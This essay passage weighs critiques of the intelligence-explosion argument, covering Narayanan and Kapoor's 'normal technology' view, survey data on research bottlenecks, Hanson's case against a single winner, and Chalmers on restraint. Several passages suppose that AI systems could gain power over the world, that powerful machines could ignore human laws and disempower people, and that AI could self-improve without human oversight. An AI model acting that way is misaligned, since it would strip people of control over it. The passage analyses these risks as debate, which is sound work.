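The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely. They deny that intelligence can be measured on one scale, but their main objection is to the step from intelligence to power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity, which changed almost everything but took decades to do so.

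A new AI method has little effect on the world until somebody turns it into a product and people change how they work. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for productivity. Factories gained much from it only after their owners reorganised them around production lines.

Learning from experience is also slow when mistakes can do serious harm. DeepMind's AlphaZero played chess against itself and within hours was better than any person. Self-driving cars also improve from data they collect as they drive, but they took more than two decades to develop because it wasn't safe to expand each round of testing too quickly.

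Narayanan and Kapoor say that this argument holds however fast AI methods improve, so it doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement failing. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan considered what would happen if a company achieved recursive self-improvement within a year. He argued that superintelligence would not automatically follow, because many of the obstacles are outside the laboratory. A superintelligence is supposed to cure diseases, for example, but testing a treatment often takes 10 to 15 years and thousands of patients.

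Narayanan's main example is software. Writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of a software engineer's work, and the rest included finding out what customers need and taking responsibility for the result. If AI did the coding instantly, the whole job would be only one and a half times as fast. In a September post, Narayanan added that even if AI did every task in a job that anyone can clearly specify, people would still have to do the work between those tasks.

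Reliability is another obstacle. An AI agent that succeeds at 70 per cent of tasks might always succeed at the same ones, so a company could safely give it those. Or it might have a 30 per cent chance of failing at any task, which would make it much less useful. Narayanan reports that accuracy rose dramatically in models released over about two years, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

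The economy has so far behaved as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. In May, three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, Thompson noted in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that GDP growth was average and unemployment was below 5 per cent. This is only weak evidence for their view, because many people who expect much faster change later, including Todd, also expected little effect by now.

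The comparison with electricity may also fail, because electricity couldn't redesign the factories that used it. An AI better than people at engineering and management might shorten the delays. Clinical trials would still take time, but people could reorganise an office or a factory much faster if AI did most of the planning.

A developer or an army could also use a superior AI immediately, without waiting for the whole economy to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a serious gap in an argument about power. They expect businesses to keep AI under control because poorly controlled systems make too many errors to be profitable. This is less reassuring if the systems become reliable, because companies would then have a reason to hand over more control.

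Faster adoption may not be safer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that change may happen too fast for slow trial and error, and recommends acting early to stop a few people from gaining extreme power. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, however, institutions will have decades to adapt.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI can far surpass people in some fields. They make the testable prediction that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Elections are partly a matter of chance, so even a perfect forecaster would make mistakes.

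Such ceilings don't exist in every field, since AI has now solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that they compare AI with people who have AI tools, and that mathematicians with such tools might have solved the same problems. But the more of the work AI does, the less an AI acting alone differs from a person using one.

### More ideas than scientists can test

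The survey by Codreanu and colleagues gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support. About 44 per cent of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to a later stage of research, such as running experiments or collecting data. In Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Codreanu explains why fields differ. A mathematician can check a proof against formal rules, but a biologist has to build a protein in the laboratory and test it in a living system.

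Checking AI's work also takes up some of the time it saves. Of the scientists who saved time, 46 per cent spent more than a quarter of it on checking, which is more than an hour and three-quarters a week for someone who saves seven hours.

Suppose a laboratory comes up with ten hypotheses a month and can test eight. AI then doubles the hypotheses to 20 a month but raises the tests only to nine. The backlog, which had been growing by two hypotheses a month, now grows by 11, while the number of results rises by only an eighth. Someone who measured progress by the number of ideas would badly overestimate it.

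The laboratory's discoveries might still increase by much more than an eighth, because it could use AI to pick the nine most promising hypotheses out of 20, instead of testing eight out of ten. A growing backlog therefore shows that testing hasn't kept up with ideas, but not how much faster the laboratory is making discoveries.

The survey also has limits. Its respondents came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI, and about a quarter of them said their backlog had shrunk. More importantly, most scientists don't do AI research, where many experiments run entirely on computers, so the survey is better evidence about how quickly a superior AI could change medicine than about whether AI could keep improving itself.

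A bottleneck may also be temporary, moving from one stage of research to another. If scientists have to wait for experiments because AI has made the earlier stages easier, then AI has already weakened one bottleneck. Experiments may be harder to speed up, though. The biomedical data scientist James Zou tells Hall that automated laboratories are mostly limited to some kinds of chemistry, and that experiments on animals are much harder to automate.

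A critic who emphasises bottlenecks can still agree with scientists who expect AI to speed up discovery. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) surveyed academic scientists enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers, and 98 per cent of respondents expected this in their own field. People who sign up for such a plan are probably more optimistic than most.

### Hanson: a faster economy without a single winner

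Hanson accepts that AI could make the world economy grow far faster than it does today. In his debate with Yudkowsky, he argued that this growth would come from many innovations across many firms, which buy from and copy one another. He therefore doubts that one AI system would improve itself in isolation, suddenly overtake everyone else and gain power over the world.

Human history gives this view some support. People became much more powerful by sharing knowledge and trading, without any one person becoming vastly more intelligent. According to Chalmers, Hanson observes that the intelligence of human communities has grown over the last 100,000 years by as much as the difference between a mouse and a human. Hanson expects ordinary growth to bring a similar gain within centuries, but Chalmers says Hanson gives no argument for such an enormous speed-up.

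Whether power stays spread out depends on how quickly competitors can copy a leader. If they are always three months behind and AI's ability doubles every year, the leader's AI is only about 19 per cent more capable than theirs. If ability doubles every month, the same delay makes the leader's AI eight times as capable. Hanson's view therefore requires copying to speed up as AI progress does.

That could happen, since AI that helps one company write software can help its competitors too. But companies also have stronger reasons for secrecy when progress is fast. Anthropic, for example, withheld evidence from METR's report, and Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2025 that the industry was becoming less open about its research.

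Even if power were spread widely among machines and no single system took over, people might still lose power to the machines collectively. Hanson compares people and machines to older and younger generations, and suggests legal contracts under which people pay machines to remain loyal. Chalmers objects that people may have too little to offer, and that machines far more powerful than people may have no reason to obey human laws. He points to how invading societies have treated indigenous peoples.

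### Chalmers: people or machines may choose to stop

Chalmers thinks that deliberate restraint is the most likely obstacle to superintelligence. A critic who agrees doesn't have to reject any of the three premises in his original argument, because Chalmers claims only that superintelligence will come if nothing prevents it. The critic can believe that an intelligence explosion is possible and expect people to prevent it because it is dangerous.

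By September 2026 OpenAI had publicly endorsed some restraint. Narayanan quotes the company as writing of fully autonomous self-improvement that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely". Narayanan would go further and regulate any process in which AI develops AI without enough human oversight. He thinks this would be more practical than regulating superintelligence or limiting computing power.

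However, a company can promise to be careful without stopping. Narayanan also says that many companies are racing towards recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark has given it a 60 per cent chance of arriving by 2028, according to Thompson. A company that wants to wait may worry that its competitors will go ahead.

Restraint also has to last. An international agreement with a 5 per cent chance of breaking down each year would have only a 36 per cent chance of surviving for 20 years. If the yearly risk were 1 per cent, that chance would be about 82 per cent. A successful agreement could give researchers time to make later systems safer, but it would not show that an explosion was impossible.

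The AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested building an "AI Nanny", a system somewhat more intelligent than people that would prevent anyone from building a more intelligent one until people understood the risks. Chalmers replied that a safe nanny would be harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, so by the time the nanny was ready, someone might already have built a more intelligent system that the nanny couldn't control. He accepted that enormous international coordination might prevent this, but doubted it was feasible.

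A critic who claims only that machine intelligence won't rise suddenly doesn't have to assume a permanent ban on new systems, because a delay between generations would be enough. In Chalmers's series of ten per cent gains, a one-year wait between generations would spread the 49 generations over about half a century, even if each new system took only days to build.
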